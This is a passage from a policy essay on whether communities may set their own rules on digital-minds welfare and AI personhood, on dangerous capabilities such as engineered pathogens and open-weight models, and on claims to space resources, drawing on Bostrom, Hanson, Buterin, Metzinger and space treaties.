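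The participants also expected rapid growth. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, their median estimate was that digital minds would together have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation.

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimates the number of AI systems that would strike people as candidates for moral concern. These systems have several of five traits: stable goals, a consistent personality, an ability to act in open-ended surroundings, a capacity to learn and change, and general intelligence. The traits are easier to observe than feelings, but a system can have all five and feel nothing. Shiller bases one set of estimates on likely demand for such systems and another on the computing power that might be available to run them.

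| Shiller's estimate | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| From demand, median | 4.8 million | 253 million |
| From demand, 97.5th percentile | 2.3 billion | 20 billion |
| From computing power, moderate growth, 0.01 percent used for such systems | 44 million | 532 million |
| From computing power, faster growth, 0.1 percent used for such systems | 508 million | 13.8 billion |

The largest figure for 2030 is almost 500 times the smallest, so the table is better evidence of uncertainty than of any particular number. It still gives a sense of the possible scale. If only one in a hundred of the 253 million systems in the median figure for 2035 were a moral patient, there would be about 2.5 million moral patients among them.

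Shiller thinks computing power is unlikely to be the main limit on the number of digital minds. The number depends more on whether people want AI that resembles a person, and the most common kinds in the median forecast are consumer products such as virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters. Local choices could therefore matter a great deal. A community that disapproved of artificial friends might have few digital minds even without a law against them.

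### The case for a worldwide ban

Metzinger proposes a worldwide ban instead of leaving such choices to communities. His charter would prohibit, until 2050, all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. He argues that science has no good theory of consciousness, and no good theory of suffering that applies to a being regardless of its hardware. So nobody can calculate the risk that people will create artificial suffering and then multiply it through rapid copying, which he calls a "suffering explosion". He thinks it is unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size.

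People who disagree about whether AI will be conscious can still accept this argument, because it requires only that AI might be conscious. Metzinger also points out that potential artificial subjects have no legal status, no part in the political process and no representation on any ethics committee. A community that creates them on its own authority takes the risk on their behalf.

The word "knowingly" makes the ban's scope unclear, however, because without a theory of consciousness, a developer can sincerely say that it doesn't know whether its next system risks being conscious. If that answer is enough to avoid the ban, the ban covers very little and gives developers a reason not to investigate. If it isn't, the ban may cover most advanced AI research. Metzinger proposes funding more research on consciousness, which should eventually reduce the uncertainty, but the ban would have to operate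 in the meantime.

Caviola and Saad asked participants about a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040. On a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), the median answer was 5, and only 8 of 65 participants rated it as bad. Supporters wanted time to improve the science and build institutions, and thought people would lose little by waiting because they could still use AI that wasn't conscious. Opponents feared that computing power would accumulate during the pause, so many digital minds would suddenly appear once it ended. They also thought the world would lose the chance to learn from a few early minds while the stakes were low.

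Some participants worried that countries refusing to join the moratorium could pull ahead and pressure the rest to break it. The ratings don't reflect that worry very well, because Caviola and Saad had told participants to set aside feasibility and enforcement. The median of 5 therefore measures support for a moratorium that works.

Metzinger writes that it would not be intellectually honest to assume that a global ban can be achieved in any realistic time, and he recommends that the EU ban the research on its own territory while seeking agreements abroad. An EU ban would be useful even without those agreements, because a laboratory that avoids creating digital suffering reduces the total whatever other laboratories do. The benefit is lost only to the extent that the work moves elsewhere.

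### What American states have decided

Caviola and Saad knew of no government that had a plan for the arrival of digital minds when they wrote. But several American states have begun to legislate on a related question, whether an AI system can be a legal person. Idaho passed a law against AI personhood in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024.

Tennessee followed in 2026 with a measure that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code. The bill became law on 28 April, after votes of 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick describes a wider exclusion that also covers the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". That description is closer to the bill as its sponsors first presented it than to the enacted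 version.

Other states may join them. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would do much the same and also prevent an AI from being anyone's spouse. Both were still bills in the versions described here.

Legislators have mostly been concerned with problems for humans. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), the Tennessee law's sponsors pointed to companies that had appointed AI chief executives and to candidates who had tried to run chatbots for public office. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports another worry, that companies could escape responsibility by blaming an AI with its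 own legal identity. These are good reasons to keep liability with humans, and would be even if the AI were conscious.

Denying personhood and denying sentience have different consequences. A dog isn't a legal person, yet cruelty to dogs is a crime throughout the United States. Tennessee's definition of "person" seems to leave room for a similar law protecting digital minds. Missouri's bill would leave much less room, because it would declare AI systems non-sentient for all purposes under state law, and a law against cruelty makes little sense for something the state has declared unable to feel.

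The Regulatory Review's essay objects that none of these laws and bills has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. It proposes a clause requiring a legislature either to renew its law after ten years or to reconsider it when a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. Both versions would still let a state refuse personhood today. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June 2026.

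States that copy one another's answer to a question they have barely debated won't learn much from comparing their laws, even if a localist might welcome all this legislation as fifty states trying things out. The essay also notes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri share one list of eleven things that can never be persons, with definitions copied from Utah's law. The list in the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 2286* includes artificial intelligence, bodies of water and weather.

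### Which rules could vary

The case for real variation between communities is stronger than these laws suggest. Nobody knows which systems are conscious, so a single worldwide rule adopted now could spread one mistake everywhere. That mistake might be cruelty to beings that suffer, or a large sacrifice of human interests for machines that feel nothing. Communities that tried different policies could also learn things they can't work out from theory, such as whether AI workers are less useful when they are allowed to refuse tasks.

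The argument from experiment holds only if communities treat digital minds with some minimum of decency. Medical research has a similar limit, since hospitals may learn by trying different treatments but not by torturing patients. If a community's experiment with digital minds goes badly, the minds suffer most of the harm, and the community may not notice.

Communities with very different views of consciousness might still agree on part of that minimum. Suppose that giving up a painful training method means a loss of 1 unit per system for the developer, but spares each system 50 units of suffering if it is conscious. Anyone who thinks the chance of consciousness is above 2 percent should then expect the benefit to outweigh the loss. A sceptical community that puts the chance at 5 percent and a convinced one that puts it at 60 percent should both accept a rule against the method. Now suppose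 that paying the same systems wages means a loss of 20 units per system, and brings each system a benefit of 50 units if it is conscious. The threshold rises to 40 percent, so only the convinced community should accept a rule requiring wages.

The example shows why the same probability can justify some protections and not others, although its numbers are invented and some people will refuse to trade profit against suffering at any exchange rate. The Regulatory Review's essay says that a 25 to 30 percent chance of inner experience within a decade does not require precautionary governance. That seems right only for expensive precautions. A community that puts the chance at zero, as the Ohio sponsor apparently does, would see no benefit in either rule, and would have to accept the cheap one as a concession to its neighbours.

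The best candidates for a common minimum are protections against severe suffering that are easy to provide. One is Bostrom and Shulman's proposal that nobody should create suffering digital minds for entertainment. Another would be a ban on needlessly painful training. The minimum would also need a rule against sending minds to places that ignore it, some form of inspection, and a limit on the votes and money that a community can gain by copying minds. Inspection is the hardest of these to accept. It could begin with the largest data centres and leave home computers alone, though this would miss some abuse.

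Communities could decide many other questions for themselves, such as whether digital minds may own property, earn wages, marry or vote in local elections, and whether people may have them as friends. A community could also refuse to create them at all. It is harder to say whether a community may create them freely so long as it treats them well because, as Metzinger argues, nobody yet knows how to ensure good treatment.

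Substantial variation may even suit people with opposed ideals. Shulman and Bostrom discuss "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being would want such minds to have everything, but most humans would not. If these minds got 99.99 percent of future resources and humans kept 0.01 percent, the person maximising well-being would lose almost nothing. Humans might also be more than 90 percent as satisfied as if they had kept everything, because Shulman and Bostrom expect advanced digital minds to make total resources astronomically large.

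A localist can picture this as a few human communities beside a great many digital ones. The bargain would be hard to keep once humans are vastly outnumbered. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold it. Human communities' safety would then depend on how other communities design their citizens, which is another reason that choice can't be wholly local.

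## May each community decide which dangerous capabilities and weapons to allow?

Disputes about dangerous capabilities are mostly about risk, since even people who disagree about whether digital minds can suffer agree that a plague harms its victims. One community may want to permit a laboratory, a weapon or an AI model because it values the benefits, while its neighbours object because a disaster would harm them too.

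Letting each community decide works tolerably well for many weapons. A town that lets its residents own hunting rifles mainly endangers those residents, and neighbouring towns can search cars at the border. Some rifles will get through, but each one can only harm people near whoever fires it, whereas an engineered pathogen could kill people on every continent.

### A weakest-link calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world has 200 communities and each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a catastrophic pathogen, whether by accident or on purpose. A community might find its own risk tolerable, since it would average one release in a thousand years. But if the chances are independent, the probability that no community releases a pathogen in a given year is 0.999^200, or about 82 percent, which leaves the world with about an 18 percent chance of at least one release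 each year.

Now suppose that 190 communities adopt strict controls that cut each one's chance to 0.001 percent. The world's chance falls to about 1.2 percent, and the ten communities that changed nothing account for more than four-fifths of it.

| Arrangement (illustrative) | World's chance per year | Over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 at 0.1 percent | 18 percent | almost certain |
| 190 at 0.001 percent, ten at 0.1 percent | 1.2 percent | 45 percent |
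| 190 at zero, ten at 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 39 percent |
| All 200 at 0.001 percent | 0.2 percent | 10 percent |

Once the 190 have acted, they can do little more on their own. Eliminating their remaining risk would lower the total only from 1.2 to 1.0 percent, but persuading the other ten to adopt the same controls would lower it to 0.2 percent.

Partial agreements are more useful in this calculation than in the example of the sea wall, where one low stretch could make every other stretch useless. Here an agreement among 190 communities removes most of the danger, assuming the risky work stops when they ban it. If it all moved to the ten permissive communities instead, each would have about twenty times its old risk, or 2 percent a year, and the world's risk would return to about 18 percent.

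The problem remains even when everyone means well. Suppose 200 well-intentioned laboratories each discover the same dangerous fact. If each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 87 percent. When many actors can each take a step alone, at least one is likely to take it even if nearly all of them judge it unwise. Bostrom and co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

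### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) makes the best-known argument that such risks call for global government. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Humanity hasn't yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

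His example of luck is nuclear weapons, which need material so difficult to produce that only nine states have them. If physics had allowed anyone to make a bomb from household materials, secrecy would have failed because other scientists would have rediscovered the method, and no government could have confiscated all the materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would have been thousands of people.

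Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. And people have many different motives, with a few (the "apocalyptic residual") willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

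Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | Main remedy |
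|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Easy nuclear weapons | Very effective policing, in every state |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
| 2b | Very many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up | Much worse global warming | Global governance |
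| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

Type 1 technologies are the hardest case for localism. In a Type 2a case, a handful of states could agree among themselves. In a Type 2b case, regulators can usually catch polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. With a Type 1 technology, a single attempt that gets through could cause a catastrophe, so every community would have to stop every attempt.

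Bostrom concludes that changing people's motives instead would help only a little. Suppose a new technology lets an average person kill at least a million people. Nobody knows in advance whether the true figure is one million, a hundred million or everyone alive, or therefore how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilization. Halving their number would prevent disaster only if the remaining half were too few to cause it. He suggests that such a reduction might lower Type 1 risk by 5 or 10 percent.

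This leaves preventive policing and global governance. To illustrate the first, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would examine the recordings in real time and alert human officers to suspicious activity. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. If a single malicious use of a pathogen could kill billions, he writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to adopt such controls or others that work equally well. In his view, a state that refused because its constitution protected privacy would be a delinquent member of the international community.

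This is probably the sharpest conflict between common safety and local values in the debate. But Bostrom claims to offer only a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He says almost nothing about how strong those other reasons are, though he grants that despots could misuse surveillance and that a captured world government might permanently end political progress.

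The power he has in mind is also narrower than general world government. It would need to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes and solve coordination problems that threaten civilization, but it wouldn't need to decide, for example, how communities run their schools.

### Is the cure worse than the risk?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in the way the Type 1 story suggests. He had seen no data series showing that small groups can do more damage than they used to, though many people in technology believe it. He also worries that extreme cases are a poor basis for law, because it is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more governance against one that more governance would cause.

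The lack of a trend is a good reason not to assume that a black ball is close. It is weaker evidence that no black ball exists. Bostrom's argument requires only one, and a technology that suddenly made mass killing easy would not show up in the data beforehand.

Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, objects that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes. Cheap vaccines or better protective equipment might protect people from an engineered disease as well as surveillance could, so faster progress in many fields may produce the antidote sooner. Bans also tend to restrain the people who were least dangerous. If an international body forbade a cheaper way to enrich uranium, companies that make reactor fuel would obey, while a state that wanted bombs might ignore the ban.

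Commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* at the Effective Altruism Forum replied that discovering an antidote is not the same as deploying it. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while a defence may have to work everywhere and all the time. Tabarrok answered that the outcome depends on relative costs, and that a true antidote must be cheap enough to counter the threat. That is a fair definition, but it doesn't establish that every threat has such an antidote or that poor communities could afford one in time.

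Tabarrok's other objection seems stronger. A government able to watch everyone would have to stay in power, and it might treat dissent as a threat to its mission. States have killed huge numbers of their own citizens, so a global surveillance state could cause a catastrophe as large as the one it was meant to prevent. Bostrom's case therefore depends on comparing these two risks, and nobody has good estimates of either.

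Surveillance might even create enemies. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarian rule radicalizes a significant share of the people who want to destroy civilization. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence, and Bostrom's reasoning implies that a moderate change in the number of such people would alter the risk only slightly. The effect would matter more while few people had access to the technology, because one embittered specialist could then raise the risk considerably.

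Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that people can identify and avoid the black balls. Such a map would help a community decide which research to forbid, but malicious people could also use it to find dangerous technologies. Someone would have to decide who could read it, and each community could hardly make that decision for itself.

### Defence as a way to keep decisions local

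Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, offers an alternative that suits localists better. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technologies that protect more than they destroy, and choose those that don't require giving more power to a central authority. Examples include air filtration, early detection of outbreaks, vaccines that can be made in many places, and more secure software.

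Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin adds an emphasis on decentralization. He argues that free and decentralized societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy people either live in constant danger or accept a protector who may never leave. He also considers central authority a likely source of danger. Governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to be responsible if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe.

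Defence would change the weakest-link calculation because fewer releases would become catastrophes. If filtered air and quick vaccines contained nine out of ten releases, the world's yearly chance of catastrophe in the example would fall from 1.2 to 0.12 percent, even if the ten permissive communities changed nothing. Defence can also work without universal cooperation. In Buterin's scenario set in 2042, an outbreak dies away even though only 60 percent of people follow basic precautions, because widespread air filtering has already slowed its spread.

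Nobody can guarantee a defence against every new weapon, and Bostrom notes that some technologies may permanently favour destruction over defence. Defences also take time to build, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Fields that advance through computation and simulation would speed up more than those that need slow experiments. A weapon that AI could design mostly on a computer might therefore arrive well before a vaccine that needs human trials.

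Buterin calls the worry about short timelines the most compelling criticism of his earlier essay. His first answer is legal liability, which would make people pay for the damage they cause. It could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, giving them a reason to secure it. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters because nobody could pay for them. Tran argues that no single state would be able to regulate or remedy catastrophic AI harms that cross borders.

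Buterin is committed to decentralization, but if liability weren't enough, he would support a way to switch off most of the world's industrial AI hardware for a year or two. To keep running, the chips would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

### What AI has added so far

The case for common rules is more urgent if AI is already helping untrained people acquire dangerous skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either ordinary internet resources alone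 or those resources plus leading AI models from mid-2025, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

AI made no significant difference to the main result. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Only nine people completed them in total, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. After pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. They devised this analysis after seeing the data, and its 95 percent range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

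Other results suggest a modest benefit. Participants with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, though this often didn't lead to finished work. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models frequently gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, but better models may do so less often.

The trial provides little evidence about trained biologists, who may gain more from AI because they can spot its mistakes. Developers' own assessments of later models give more cause for concern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, although it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This isn't independent evidence, but Anthropic had some commercial reason to play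 down the danger.

A community can keep out a model with dangerous capabilities for a while. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, a local law can require the company to refuse certain requests or stop serving the area. The ban becomes much less effective once residents can download an open-weight model with the same capabilities, so it works for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

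Open-weight models still lag behind closed ones. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, the leading closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 in September 2026, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The gap in points doesn't translate directly into months, and the index doesn't measure dangerous biological skill. If the lag for a particular skill were nine months, a community would have that long to strengthen its laboratories and hospitals before its ban began to fail.

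One community's decision to publish an open-weight model can also raise the risk in every community. Suppose that, in the earlier example with 190 careful communities and ten permissive ones, such a model tripled each community's chance of releasing a pathogen. The yearly chance of a release somewhere in the world would rise from 1.2 to 3.5 percent.

### How much risk is acceptable?

With better evidence, communities could estimate how likely a disaster is and how much a safeguard would reduce the chance, but they would still have to decide how much privacy or medical progress to give up for that reduction. That is a value question, and reasonable people will answer it differently. A country that loses many children to an endemic disease may accept a risky laboratory that is working on a cure, while a country without the disease has much less to gain.

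Most of the risk from a dangerous capability falls outside the country that allows it, which is a problem for the localist view that each country should make its own trade-off. A community of 40 million makes up 0.5 percent of a world population of 8 billion. If a pathogen threatened everyone equally, a community weighing only its own interests would count 0.5 percent of the expected harm. It would also undercount any benefits that spread abroad, such as a vaccine, so foreigners might not always want stricter rules.

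Surveillance involves a similar trade-off. Suppose worldwide monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1.2 to 0.2 percent, and the catastrophe would kill 15 percent of humanity. The monitoring would save 12 million lives a year on average, which looks like an overwhelming case for it. If the true reduction in risk were a thousand times smaller, it would save 12,000 lives a year, and many people would prefer to keep their privacy. Even people who accepted the larger figure could reject the monitoring if they thought the system had a fair chance of becoming a permanent tyranny.

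One compromise would set a common limit on the risk that a community may impose on outsiders and let each community choose how to stay within it. One might inspect laboratories, while another might forbid the most dangerous research. But if the limit were an annual accident risk of 0.001 percent, nobody could verify compliance by counting accidents, since a community exactly at that limit would average one accident every 100,000 years. The common rule would have to require practices that inspectors can see, such as secure storage and staff screening, which would leave communities less freedom than a limit on risk alone.

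### What the weapons conventions leave to each country

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 combines a common prohibition with national implementation. It forbids its members to develop, produce or keep biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Each member must take whatever measures are necessary to prevent such work on its territory, but the treaty largely lets it choose them. The treaty has no inspectorate, but a member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action.

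This arrangement respects local choice but gives outsiders little assurance. The Soviet Union helped found the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly ran a huge weapons programme that violated it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a similar prohibition and a much stronger system of checks. Members must pass criminal laws, set up a national authority and declare certain chemicals and the plants that handle them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors, and in 2023 it confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. The organisation's investigators concluded that Syria's air force used chemical weapons in 2017, four years after Syria joined.

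Both treaties restrict activities largely according to their purpose, because the same organism or chemical can be used for medicine or war. They therefore already forbid member states to use AI to develop these weapons. But neither treaty specifies which AI models a member's companies may sell or release. A member could sincerely believe it had taken every necessary measure and still permit an open-weight release that its neighbours considered reckless.

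The chemical treaty is the better precedent where inspectors have something large to visit, such as a factory or a data centre. Inspecting every small laboratory would be much harder, and trying to find every copy of a downloaded model would be hopeless. A common rule therefore has to apply before a model is released. How far that rule should also govern the training of powerful models is a separate question.

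Another difficulty is that treaties take time. The chemical treaty came into force four years after countries began signing it. If AI made technology advance ten times faster and diplomacy didn't speed up, countries would have forty years' worth of new weapons to consider in those four years.

### Where communities could still differ

A strict international ban can still leave countries free to disagree about values. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, forbids tear gas as a method of warfare but lets governments use it to control riots at home. One country can let its police use tear gas while another bans it as cruel, and neither decision weakens the ban on chemical warfare.

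A common rule could forbid communities to build weapons of mass destruction or release tools that make them much easier to build. Any community could still ban risky research that the rule allowed. Communities could also decide who may use powerful AI for ordinary biology, how severely to punish violations, and how much to spend on protection. They could set their own policies on weapons whose effects are mostly local, as long as they took steps against smuggling.

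Partial measures would leave more room for differences between communities than worldwide mass surveillance would. Bostrom suggests starting with background checks for certain laboratory staff, better tracking of key materials, and closer checks on the customers of biotechnology suppliers. These steps affect a small number of people and businesses, so a community that values privacy could probably accept them without watching its citizens at home. But they would offer less protection, since they are effective only while dangerous work requires materials or equipment that someone can control.

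If a Type 1 technology needed neither, a community's right to refuse surveillance would be very hard to defend. Its neighbours could fairly ask how else it would prevent even a single attack. But until such a technology appears, they would be asking the community to give up a freedom to guard against a danger that may not exist. If they wait for proof, there may be no time left to build the safeguards. Communities could reasonably disagree about which mistake is worse, but only unnecessary surveillance would leave everyone else a chance to correct the mistake, provided it can later be dismantled.

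## Who may claim space and other shared resources?

A claim to new territory is harder to undo than a government surveillance system, because the claimant usually grows stronger by using the territory. Space is the largest territory that nobody yet controls. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, and some materials that are scarce on Earth are far more abundant in asteroids and on the Moon.

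For most of the space age, people could put off deciding who may claim resources in space, because human miners on an asteroid would need air, food and a way home. Advanced AI could remove that obstacle by automating a whole industry, including the factories that build its machines. If robots could make more robots from local materials, a country would only have to launch the first few. Nobody has built such a system or knows how long it would take, but very fast technological progress could make the question urgent within a decade or two.

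In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a race for off-world resources to Russia's territorial expansion. Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it is still powerful largely because of that land. A country that reached space resources first could also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. It might do so without attacking anyone or making any other country poorer in absolute terms, so its rivals would have no obvious moment to object.

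The heat produced by rapid growth could push industry into space. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, their heat would warm the planet by around 25°C, regardless of greenhouse gas levels. Earth's capacity to shed heat is therefore also a shared resource, and a few fast-growing communities could use it up.

### What a five-year head start is worth

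Suppose two claimants want a resource of one million units. Each starts with one unit and doubles its holdings every year, but one starts five years earlier.

| Years after the first claimant starts | First claimant holds | Second claimant holds | Share of the resource taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 | 0.003 percent |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 0.1 percent |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1,024 | 3.4 percent |
| Just under 20 | about 970,000 | about 30,000 | 100 percent |

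Five doublings make the first claimant 32 times as large as the second, and the ratio stays the same. When the resource runs out, the first claimant has about 97 percent of it. Yet after fifteen years, more than 96 percent of the resource is still unclaimed. A second claimant that waited for signs of scarcity before asking for a treaty would have less than five years left to negotiate one.

The result is lopsided because each claimant's holdings double every year. If each claimant instead added 50,000 units a year, the first would end with 62.5 percent. The result also depends on both claimants growing at the same rate. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would, because countries that are behind can copy technology that the leader had to invent. If the second claimant doubled its holdings every nine months instead of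 every year, it would end with about 45 percent.

Forethought, a research organisation, leaves open whether a race for space would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the race coming. But even a proportional split could make a temporary lead permanent. A country that had 90 percent of world output during the race could keep 90 percent of the resources long after other countries had caught up with its technology.

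A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* objected that space may not matter much to this competition, because the economy has so much room to grow on Earth that a leader could become dominant before leaving it. The post's author replied that space might have first-mover advantages too. For example, the leader might be able to obstruct rivals that try to follow. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* considers whether a country could leave Earth and then fill important orbits with debris, delaying its rivals for years. The article finds that accidental debris is unlikely to block launches, even if collisions set off further collisions, but treats deliberate obstruction as a separate danger.

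### How a race could burn what it is for

A race for resources might also waste them. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of interstellar colonization in which small probes, or "seeds", land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies, and launch more seeds. The colonies have varied aims, nobody controls them all, and an unclaimed oasis goes to whoever arrives first.

In a simplified form of the model, the number of successors that a colony can expect is

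G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. Suppose a colony has gathered a billion units, a seed costs a thousand, and one seed in a thousand survives. G is then 1,000. The colony could launch much sooner, or pay for much faster seeds, and still have successors. If some colonies do this, their descendants pull ahead and become the new front. The process continues until G falls to 1, because a colony that sacrificed any more for speed would tend to die out.

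Colonies that stop to build something lasting fall behind, so the front of expansion consists of those that didn't stop, even if nobody wanted this outcome. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind may keep their ancestors' preferences and hurry after the front instead of settling down. If he is right, a community that spent resources on anything besides expansion would fall behind one that spent everything on expansion, whatever either thought the resources were for.

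*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that selection of this kind needs many generations. Hanson's colonists travel fairly short distances and stop often. If probes could fly directly to very distant targets, there would be few generations, and competition might shape behaviour differently. Direct flight looks physically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the Sun produces enough energy in under a minute to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light. Direct flight would make the initial claims matter even more, because one round of launches could decide who got most of the reachable galaxies.

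Hanson's assumption that there are no property rights is also open to question. He made it partly because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim against seeds travelling near the speed of light, and he left coordination among colonies for later research. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. The wildfire is therefore a prediction of what happens without a common rule, and the best time to make such a rule is before the first departure. There may be some time to do this, because in two cases that Hanson analysed in 1998, colonists did better to wait until growth at home had slowed.

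### What space law already settles

The main common rule is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds all the major space powers. Article I leaves every state free to explore and use space but requires that this be done for the benefit of all countries, and calls it "the province of all mankind". Article II bars "national appropriation" of space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. According to Gilbert and Bazilian (2020), the drafters wanted to prevent a land rush.

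The Space Review argues that the treaty reflects a Cold War assumption that states would enter and manage space. Companies now do much of the work in space, but Article VI still makes each state responsible for what its companies do and requires the state to supervise them.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company can own the metal it mines from an asteroid, given that it cannot own the asteroid itself. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where no country owns the water but a crew owns its catch. They add that the Outer Space Treaty expressly permits the use of space, and that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated the Moon rocks they brought home as their own. Opponents reply that Article II of the treaty rules out appropriation "by means of use", and that selling metal for private profit seems inconsistent with using space for the benefit of all countries.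 Gilbert and Bazilian reported in 2020 that Russia's official position was that international law forbids space mining, even as Russia began developing the technology.

The fishing comparison seems reasonable for a few tonnes of rock. It becomes much weaker when a company can remove the whole asteroid, because the company would then have everything that ownership could have given it. Sunlight raises a similar problem, because a country could surround the Sun with solar collectors and block its neighbours' light without claiming any celestial body.

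The Moon Agreement of 1979 declares the Moon, other bodies in the solar system and their resources the common heritage of mankind. It forbids ownership of resources that have not been extracted, and commits its members to set up an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. That regime must share the benefits equitably, giving special weight both to developing countries and to those that contributed to the exploration. Fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

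Several countries have instead passed laws of their own. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens rights over the space resources they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The United States and seven partners signed a set of principles called the Artemis Accords in 2020. Dozens of countries have since joined, but China and Russia have not. The accords say that extraction is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones", in which countries give notice of their activities and coordinate to avoid harmful interference. The zones are meant to be temporary, but one around a mine that never closed could keep others away indefinitely.

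Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) notes that it is still unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. It recommends norms for small-scale mining that would also work well at a very large scale. The Moon could be the first place to test such norms. Georgia Tech warns that the lack of clear rules there may cause an international crisis as more countries and companies arrive. It urges the United States and its allies to open talks with China and Russia.

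### Orbits, radio spectrum and a million data centres

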